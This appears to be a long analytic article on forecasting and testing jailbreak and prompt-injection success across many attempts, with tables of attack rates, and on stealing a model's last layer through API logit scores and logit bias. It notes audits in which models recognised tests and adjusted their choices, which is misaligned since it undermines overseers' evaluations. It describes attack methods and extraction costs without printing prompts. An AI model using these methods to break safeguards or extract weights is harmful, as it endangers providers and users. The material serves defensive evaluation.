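A simple forecast estimates the chance of breaking each target within k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate observed on that target. It fails because a target with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so its forecast stays at zero however large k becomes. Some of those targets have a true success rate of one in 500 and would probably be broken within 1,000 attempts.

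Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, who also give the Beta derivation above, built a method called SABER to avoid this. It works in three steps:

1. Make n attempts on each target and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. The zeros then count as evidence about how many hard targets there are, without fixing the p of any one of them.
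3. Take the measured failure rate at n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α to get the failure rate at N attempts.

The last step repeats the calculation for Opus 4.5, but estimates α from the results on every target rather than from two points on the average curve.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges, 12 combinations in all. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple forecast 77.2%. SABER's largest error was about six points. Nine of its 12 predictions were too low and two were too high, so defenders should expect the true success rate to be slightly higher than it predicts. Microsoft's page on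 the paper offers the method as a Python package.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Such estimates could help a provider decide where to cap attempts.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with k. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specially trained attack model at one attempt but overtook it by 15. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a 93% success rate, compared with 75% for the trained model. A test that makes only one attempt per target could therefore lead the defender to work on the wrong attack.

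### Power law or exponential

All these forecasts assume that the power law continues. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it sometimes gives way to a much faster fall. Their formula for large k is

average failure ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

μ depends on the safest target in the set. If some targets are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest target has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe answer on each attempt, the last factor equals 0.99^k, which is 0.37 at 100 attempts and 0.00004 at 1,000. Someone who tested only up to 20 attempts, where the factor is still 0.82, could easily mistake the curve for a power law and predict that many targets would survive 1,000 attempts when almost none would.

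In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the exponential part appeared when they added optimised adversarial text to requests sent to small open-weight models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Against a stronger OpenAI model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Under a strong enough attack, no target stays close to perfectly safe.

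*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this account of its end. Biroli made up to 10,000 varied attempts on each of 400 harmful requests to two small open-weight models, and found no fixed exponent. On one model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The exponent implied by the Opus 4.5 figures also rises, from 0.16 over the first tenfold increase in attempts to 0.25 over the second.

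Biroli attributes the exponential part to the finite size of the test set. In any finite list of requests, one is the hardest. Once attacks on the others have succeeded, the average failure rate depends only on that request's own (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. When he drew smaller random subsets from the list, the shift to exponential decline came after fewer attempts.

Biroli's alternative distribution has fewer extremely hard targets than the Beta distribution. When it was fitted on up to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, its predictions of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Depending on the judge, a plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. The models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and in most experiments Biroli varied the input by adding noise to the model's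 internal representation of the text, which a black-box attacker cannot do.

The two accounts disagree about whether the faster fall comes from the model or the test set. Either way, a provider that fits a power law to a small test will overestimate how many targets survive a large attack. The forecasts that underestimated attack success in the Best-of-N and SABER experiments are consistent with this.

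### Targets that never fall

The opposite error is also possible. If 37% of the targets have a p of exactly zero, as in the last row of the Opus 4.5 table, success never exceeds 63%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Feng and colleagues allow for this in an extension of SABER, where attacks never succeed on a fixed share of targets and the power law applies only to the rest.

A p of zero is realistic when the attacker keeps sending the same text to a filter that always gives the same verdict on it, but less so once the attacker varies the request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in a defense that asks the model to judge and answer the request in a single call. Each attempt draws a new safety verdict, so even an unchanged request can eventually get through. They recommend a separate screening call with no randomness, though they did not measure how much delay it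 would add or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

No test can distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. A target with a p of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of being broken within 3,000. Treating a target that survives testing as immune is therefore only safe if the attacker cannot make many more attempts than the tester did.

A faulty test can also make targets look immune. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that in one of their early experiments they had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling switched off, so they had in effect made only one attempt. To check for this error, they count the distinct answers for each target. A low count may indicate the error, though a filter that returns a standard refusal will also produce a low count.

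### Attackers who learn

Every formula so far treats the attempts as draws from the same distribution, so the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. This describes random variation well, but not search programs that keep their best prompts and improve them. Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks from his model.

Anthropic's system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and reports a second test with an attacking program that adapts. In coding tasks with extended thinking, the program succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 0.3% of single attempts and on 10.0% of targets when it had 200 attempts to refine its attack. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.7% and 70.0%. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would have succeeded on 45% of targets, so differences between targets still limited the attacker.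 But the success rates at 1 and 200 attempts do not yield a usable exponent, because the attacks changed during the run.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures the attacker's effort in computing power instead of attempts, and covers methods that optimise or refine their prompts as well as plain sampling. It fits success with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. That plateau applies to one method, and a different method can follow a different curve. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but only 274 after adding another known technique. A forecast from the first curve would have overestimated the attempts needed for the second attack by a factor of 22.

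### Judges that are wrong once in a thousand

Testers can't read millions of answers, so they use another model to judge which ones count as successes. The chance that the judge wrongly counts at least one success on a target grows with the number of attempts, k, just as the chance of a real success does. If the judge mislabels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that never complies will appear to comply on 63% of targets at 1,000 attempts and on almost all of them at 10,000.

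The effect is large in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the testers repeated unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% according to a crude check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a stricter judging model, and 42% according to an informal review by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several attacks and corrected their success rates for the share of the judge's flags that were right. In the case it highlights, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least.

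Biroli had people check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. The smaller model's curve turned exponential after roughly 100 attempts under the lenient judge, but had not by 10,000 under the stricter one. A steady rate of false positives would by itself produce the exponential turn, because it gives even the safest target a minimum apparent p, which is Halder and colleagues' condition for exponential growth. Anyone who sees a sudden acceleration at large k should check the judge before drawing conclusions about the model.

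One remedy, proposed in *The Great Pretender* (2026), is to run the judge several times on each answer and count a success only if every verdict agrees. If the errors were independent, three verdicts would cut a 1% false positive rate to one in a million. Repetition does not help when the judge misclassifies an answer every time, so someone still has to read the flagged answers. Hughes and colleagues read all of theirs. A tester with less time should start with the targets that show a single success in hundreds of attempts, because one wrong flag there means counting a target as broken when it resisted every attempt, and those targets largely determine the forecast.

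## Test the model with as many attempts as an attacker will have

Forecasts from short tests can miss badly, so the surest way to learn what an attacker achieves in 200 attempts is to make 200 attempts. The tester has to settle five questions first:

1. How many attempts does the attacker get on each target?
2. What does the attacker see after a failed attempt?
3. Are the attacks fixed in advance, or does the attacker adapt them to the model's answers?
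4. Which numbers will the tester report? One average is not enough. A useful report gives the success rate at several values of k, with the service's safeguards on and off.
5. Who confirms that a success is real?

The main tests published in 2026 answered these questions differently, and each answer can change the result several times over.

### Choose the number of attempts from the threat

Someone who queries a model through an account can keep trying until the provider stops them or their money runs out. If a provider usually suspends an account after 20 flagged requests, and an attacker could plausibly get ten accounts, the test should allow 200 attempts on each target, because an attacker who wants one particular thing can use all 200 on it.

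In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets one attempt each time an agent reads the planted text. On a popular webpage, that could mean thousands of attempts, although they would all use the same text.

Testing with only a few attempts can miss a serious weakness. If ten independent attempts all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 200 failures, that upper limit drops to 1.5%.

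The tester also has to define an attempt, because published tests count different things. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to try to get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt in that study can be a whole search on one request, and one search method ran for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams, or 96 queries. That method's success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 7.7%, which isn't comparable with another test's rate for a single query.

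### Fix what the attacker sees after a failure

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text that an agent would find in an email, file or webpage, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action without telling its user.

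The participants saw the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and read the agent's reply after every attempt. They could keep trying before they asked for a verdict, and they made four attempts on average for each one they submitted. Someone who plants text on a real webpage has almost none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks, because participants could not follow up on an agent's reply.

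Franco's results show roughly how much feedback helps an attacker. One method rewords each request persuasively, once, without seeing any answer. Another, the tree search that Mehrotra and colleagues introduced, revises its prompts after reading the model's answers. Against Claude Fable 5, the single rewording succeeded on 0.4% of requests and the tree search on 5.0%. Against Opus 4.8, the figures were 3.0% and 8.5%. The tree search also sends more queries, so feedback explains only part of the gap. Against the newer Fable 5.1, the rates were close, at 7.6% and 8.8%, so hiding the answers from an attacker would have done little to protect that model.

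A provider testing its own service should show the test attacker whatever the service returns. If the service labels a blocked request as blocked by a classifier, the test attacker should see the label. The test should also allow the same resets as the service, including edits to earlier turns.

### Use fixed attacks to compare models and adaptive ones to find their limits

A fixed test sends every model the same attacks, so it is easy to repeat and good for comparing models. The best-known example from 2026 is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI companies. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which come from a competition in which people tried to make models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. The organisers chose attacks that had worked on several models.

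Anthropic used this benchmark in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%. The most robust model from any other company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% at 15 attempts, and the least robust GPT-5.6 variant had 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference in testing probably doesn't favor Claude.

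Newer models have replaced most of these. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, though a jailbreak is a different attack from a prompt injection.

The main weakness of a fixed test is that its attacks become outdated. Anthropic dropped the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 figures because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The number of attacks in a test also limits k, the number of attempts it can measure. The new benchmark allows about 40 different attempts per scenario.

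Test results also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark filled with attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. If the tested model was itself a source of the attacks, the benchmark will make it look more vulnerable than it is, which is why Anthropic marks its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable.

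In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from the model's answers or trains on the test scenarios beforehand. Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The result depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so a score of 0% may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. According to VentureBeat, every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding setting failed in a February 2026 test with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade had succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, but the attacker had probably also improved, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much each contributed.

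A tester can deal with this by running the old model again whenever the attacker changes. Anthropic did so when it tested Opus 4.8 alongside Opus 5. Franco used a newer attacking model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1 but did not rerun its predecessor, Fable 5. Over the two attack methods used on all three models, attacks succeeded on 8.2% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Fable 5, and the newer attacker may account for some of that increase. Franco argues that it can't explain everything, because the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half, and a stronger attacker would not have made the model safer. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

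### Report success at several values of k

For each model, Anthropic's adaptive tests measure the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The results below are for models using extended thinking. The safeguards were probes that scan incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser only, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

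| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
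| Graphical interface, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
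| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, about one attempt in 180 succeeded against Opus 5, both in coding and in the graphical interface. But with 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 13 coding scenarios, a third of the total, and in only one of the 14 graphical ones. The roughly 45 coding successes were spread over those 13 scenarios, while all of the roughly 15 graphical successes came from a single scenario, which the developer can study and perhaps fix.

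The browser results show the same effect between models. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but attackers succeeded at least once in almost the same number of scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5.

Attack success rose most sharply with the number of attempts in Opus 4.6's results for a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, as it did for Opus 5, the two 200-attempt rates correspond to 11 and eight scenarios. With so few scenarios, each one changes the score by about seven points, so a difference of one or two scenarios is weak evidence.

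A refusal rate, such as Astra's 91.5% in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, has the same problem as a single-attempt score. If the model always answers the same 8.5% of requests and always refuses the rest, ten attempts at each request will still succeed on 8.5% of them. If every request has an 8.5% chance of being answered on each attempt, ten attempts will succeed on 59% of them.

Testers who make independent attempts do not need a separate run for each k. If c of the n attempts on a target succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains at least one success is

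1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 200 attempts, for example, the estimate at 15 attempts is 15/200, or 7.5%. Averaging over the targets gives the attack success rate at k. The method doesn't work for an adaptive attacker, whose 150th attempt is usually better than the first, so there the tester has to record when each success came. In both cases the report should include the number of successes on each target.

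### Run everything with safeguards on and off

Testing with the safeguards on measures what an attacker faces today, and repeating the test with them off shows what defenses remain if an attacker gets past them or someone misconfigures them.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates why a developer needs to test a model both with and without its separate safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's model before its release in November. In one test, it asked for help with evading biological screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. But when SecureBio tested an early version with the separate biology classifiers switched off, the model itself rarely refused, a fault that testing only the complete product would have missed. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request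 in the test.

The results for Mythos 5 in the browser show a similar pattern. Attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them, so nearly all of the protection came from the safeguards. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* leaves out the safeguards, but the text explains that Opus 5 had no successful attacks only with the stronger safeguards, called auto mode, switched on. That result comes from only ten attempts per scenario, and with 129 scenarios, the true share in which attackers would succeed within ten attempts could still be about 2%.

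Someone who tests a model through a public service may be measuring the model and its safeguards together without noticing. In Franco's study, Fable 5 returned an empty answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, the tree search succeeded almost equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under this attack to its declining to engage. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable comes with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so some of the empty answers may have come from classifiers rather than the model. An empty answer protects the public either way, but the developer needs to know which part produced it, because an attacker who gets around a classifier will then face only the model.

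The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, and 32% of those of Opus 5, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits were not attack tests, but a model that suspects a test could plausibly be more careful than usual. A partial remedy is to build scenarios from real work. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, based their coding scenarios on authentic agent sessions.

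### Confirm each success with more than one judge

When the model being tested is an agent, a program can do part of the judging. In the Gray Swan competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply concealed it. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also met the conditions for its reply in about half of those, so its published success rate was 8.5%. A bank worried about unauthorised transfers should focus on the 16%, because it loses the money even if the agent reports the transfer. The tester should define success before seeing the results.

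No mechanical check can determine whether text is harmful, so Franco used five models from five companies as judges. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged it harmful. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the answers it saw and the most lenient 67%. For the two attack methods used on all three models, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough and 1.4% if the verdict had to be unanimous. Opus 4.8 was the least robust model when one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 was the least robust when three or more were required. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, so that result is much more reliable than the order of the other two.

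Franco's search programs used their own scorer to flag likely successes, and the panel saw only those answers, so it could remove false successes but could not find missed ones. Anyone who checks the flagged answers by hand should read them in full. Franco read a sample of the answers that all five judges had marked as harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the request asked for. A reviewer who skimmed the first lines would have counted these as safe.

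### Early success and persistence

If every target has some chance of failing on each attempt, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. Security experts tend to expect something like this of prompt injection. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that prevention is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

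Franco's study seems to be evidence against this. Its tree search had at most three rounds, and the first round produced 52% of the successes against Fable 5 and 54% of those against Fable 5.1. The longer method, which had up to 12 rounds, also had most of its successes against Opus 4.8 in the first two. Franco concludes that additional rounds have diminishing returns for an attacker.

This is good evidence about the first few rounds but very weak evidence about the thousandth. Suppose 5% of requests have a 50% chance of succeeding in each round and the other 95% can never succeed. After three rounds, the attacker has succeeded on 4.4% of requests, with 57% of the successes in the first round. If the other 95% instead have a one in 1,000 chance per round, the success rate after three rounds is 4.7%, with 56% of the successes in the first round. The two cases look the same in a short test,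 and both resemble Franco's results for Fable 5. But after 1,000 rounds, the attacker has succeeded on 5% of requests in the first case and 65% in the second.

The searches may also have stopped too soon. Each ended when its own scorer reported a success, but for the longer method against Opus 4.8, the panel rejected 84% of those reports. In many of these cases, the search had presumably stopped before the model answered the request, and more rounds might have succeeded.

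The Gray Swan competition ran far longer. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, and participants could reuse what had worked, so the rise may not reflect persistence alone. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario on average, and withstood all of them in 24 of 37 scenarios. Successes against some weaker models began to rise much faster after several thousand attempts, around the time that participants found templates that worked widely. One participant used a single template, with small changes, for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Against these models, persistence helped more by leading participants to widely effective methods than through repeated attempts on one target.

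A sensible test therefore looks for both kinds of weakness. With 100,000 queries and 1,000 targets, a tester could first make ten attempts on every target, using 10,000 queries to find the easy ones. The remaining 90,000 queries would allow 1,000 attempts on each of 90 targets picked at random from those that resisted the first stage. If the first stage succeeds on 100 targets and the second on nine of the 90, attacks would succeed on about 19% of all targets within roughly 1,000 attempts. Spreading the queries evenly would have given each target only 100 attempts, and the tester would have had to guess how many more targets would fail by 1,000.

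## Limit what queries and data transfers reveal about the weights

An attacker can also use many queries to learn about the model itself. Every answer depends on the weights, so a long series of harmless answers can reveal some of the weights. A test that counts only forbidden answers will not detect this.

The phrase "model theft" covers three things. A customer can calculate some of the weights from the model's answers. An intruder can break into the provider's computers and copy the file that contains all the weights. A competitor can use distillation to imitate the model without learning any weights. A provider can largely prevent the calculation by changing what its API returns, and it can make the file slow to copy. Neither measure stops distillation, which needs only ordinary answers.

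### How scores reveal the last layer

Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Most of the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a table of weights to get one score per token. The vector's length, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, the hidden dimension is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

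A toy model with a hidden dimension of two and a vocabulary of five words shows why it matters what queries reveal about the weights. Each word has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first hidden number plus the second weight times the second hidden number.

| Word | Weights | Score on prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Score on prompt B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Score on prompt C, hidden vector (5, 0) |
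|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| milk | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| rain | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| snow | 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| wind | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose an attacker sees the scores but not the weights or the hidden vectors. In every row, the score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. The same would hold for any further prompt, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here the rank is two, so the attacker learns that the hidden dimension is two.

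Columns A and B also contain the layer in altered form. They give the attacker a pair of numbers for each word: (3, 1) for tea, (1, 2) for milk, (4, 3) for rain and so on. Rain's pair is the sum of tea's and milk's, as it is in the true weights. The attacker lacks only the four numbers that convert one set of pairs into the other. The model's answers can't reveal these numbers, however many the attacker collects, because a model with a converted last layer, and the opposite conversion just before it, would give exactly the same scores. Researchers therefore say that the attack recovers the layer "up to" a linear change. With a hidden dimension of 2,048, the missing conversion has about 4.2 million numbers.

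Real scores contain rounding errors, so a new list of scores is never an exact mixture of the old ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, handled this by looking for the point where the strength of successive directions in the data drops sharply. On five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757, the number they found.

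### The attack on commercial models

Carlini and colleagues then tried this on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. The API returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, as log probabilities, which put the scores on a common scale. Its logit bias setting, which developers use to ban words or steer the output, also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens. The researchers could use this setting to raise low-ranked tokens into the top five and read about four new scores per query.

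| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer | Queries for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | under 20 million |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | under 40 million |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | under 400 million (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | under 400 million (estimate) |

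Finding the hidden dimension costs less because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than there are dimensions, not for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. The researchers did not recover the last layer of either GPT-3.5 Turbo model, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish those models' hidden dimensions.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension. The estimate was partly a guess. Their data pointed to a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would have inflated the measurement.

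The attack recovered only the last layer. In LLaMA 7B, that layer has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total, and in the 65-billion-parameter version it has about 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers are not connected by simple multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. The last layer alone is not enough to run the model, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. However, the hidden dimension gives some indication of the whole model's size, which companies often keep secret from competitors.

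### Compare the possible restrictions

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers privately warned them. A provider in this position has several options, some of which protect much more than others.

If the provider hides the scores but still lets customers adjust them, the attack still works, but more slowly. An attacker can raise a token's score until the model chooses it, and the size of the adjustment shows how far its score was below the top score. Carlini and colleagues' best method without visible scores needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as their best method with visible scores. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimate that hiding the scores raises the price of mapping the possible outputs of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo from $410 to about $16,400. Only the first attacker has to pay this, because once someone has published the map, others can use it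 to work out all 100,000 scores from about 4,000 of them.

Removing score adjustment stops the 2024 attacks, but developers lose a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve one of its main uses. The list could still leak information if the API also returns probabilities, because banning a token slightly raises the probabilities of all the others by an amount that depends on the banned token. Providers that offer such a list should probably return no scores with it.

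Adding random noise to the scores also makes them less useful to honest customers, and an attacker can average much of it away. If the noise is new on each query, averaging 100 repeats of a query cuts the error tenfold. Carlini and colleagues also tried adding false dimensions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 hidden dimensions. This hides the model's size with little effect on its answers, but it does not hide the real weights. A differently designed last layer would remove the weakness, but an existing model would need expensive retraining.

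The provider could also limit how many adjusted queries customers may send about each prompt, because an attacker needs at least as many scores per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions. The provider would then have to track each prompt across all accounts, which creates a privacy problem. A limit based on the number of hidden dimensions would also reveal that number, which the limit was meant to protect.

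Shah and colleagues propose detection, rate limits or access policies if gradual extraction through the API proves to be a realistic threat. For the last layer, removing the information the attack uses from the API's responses is a stronger defense, because extra time and accounts then don't help the attacker. The attack is so cheap that making it ten times as expensive would only raise its cost on babbage from $12 to $120. A limit of 1,000 queries a minute per account would stretch 40 million queries over 28 days, but an attacker with ten accounts would need less than three days. Scores the attacker has already collected also remain useful until the provider replaces the model.

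Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers don't need to restrict their APIs. The same measurements let customers check which model they are paying for and notice unannounced changes to it. In the researchers' view, this benefit outweighs the harm, because knowing the hidden dimension doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model. That is reasonable for the hidden dimension alone, but a provider that wants to protect the weights against undiscovered attacks will still prefer to return less data, and can offer customers another way to verify the model.

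### What later research recovered

Providers have returned less information about token scores since 2024, but not consistently. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still described OpenAI's API as letting users adjust token scores and see the top token's log probability, which together are enough to work out the other scores. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a score only for the token the model produced and no longer accept adjustments.

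OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page still lists both settings but warns that support differs between models. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer found that GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Others received a message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities at all. A provider should therefore test every model with every combination of settings, because an old model left with permissive settings can still be attacked.

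Ellis and colleagues tested what an attacker can still learn from one score per token. They sent unusual prompts that made the model's output very unpredictable, and repeated them until the same large set of tokens had appeared under many different prompts. This gave them a table like the toy one, and they estimated its rank. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. The attack recovered no weights, and it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. A typical run took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million.

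They also estimated the number of layers and total parameters from how long the model took to respond to long prompts, using only 10 million tokens. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers knew the hidden dimension. They tested on models they ran themselves, where timing is more predictable than on a busy commercial service. OpenAI pads the pieces of its streamed answers so that they do not vary in size. This protects against someone watching the customer's network traffic, but the customer can still time the answer. Ellis and colleagues also mention a method that estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, which requires only text. API restrictions probably can't keep a model's approximate size secret.

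Score adjustment can reveal more than researchers assumed in their 2024 studies. The attacks in those studies recovered only the differences between scores, because in exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing a customer can see. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that this rounding can reveal the scores' actual values, even if the service returns only the chosen token. Their method worked on all 128 test inputs to a small open model in each of three programs for running language models. In a separate experiment, they recovered the whole last layer of another small model, again up to a linear change.

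Chen and Gong also found a simple fix for the additional leak. If the service subtracts the highest score from all the scores before applying the customer's adjustments, the output no longer reveals their actual values. In their tests, this removed every difference they had detected, and the model still chose the same tokens. But the differences between scores remain exposed, so a provider that keeps score adjustment is still vulnerable to the slower form of the 2024 attack.

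Complete lists of scores are even more dangerous. The algorithm in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses them to recover further parameters of the output layer by fitting an ellipse to the scores. It works on models that rescale their hidden vectors in a standard way. No major provider needs to return such lists, and this attack is a good reason not to start.

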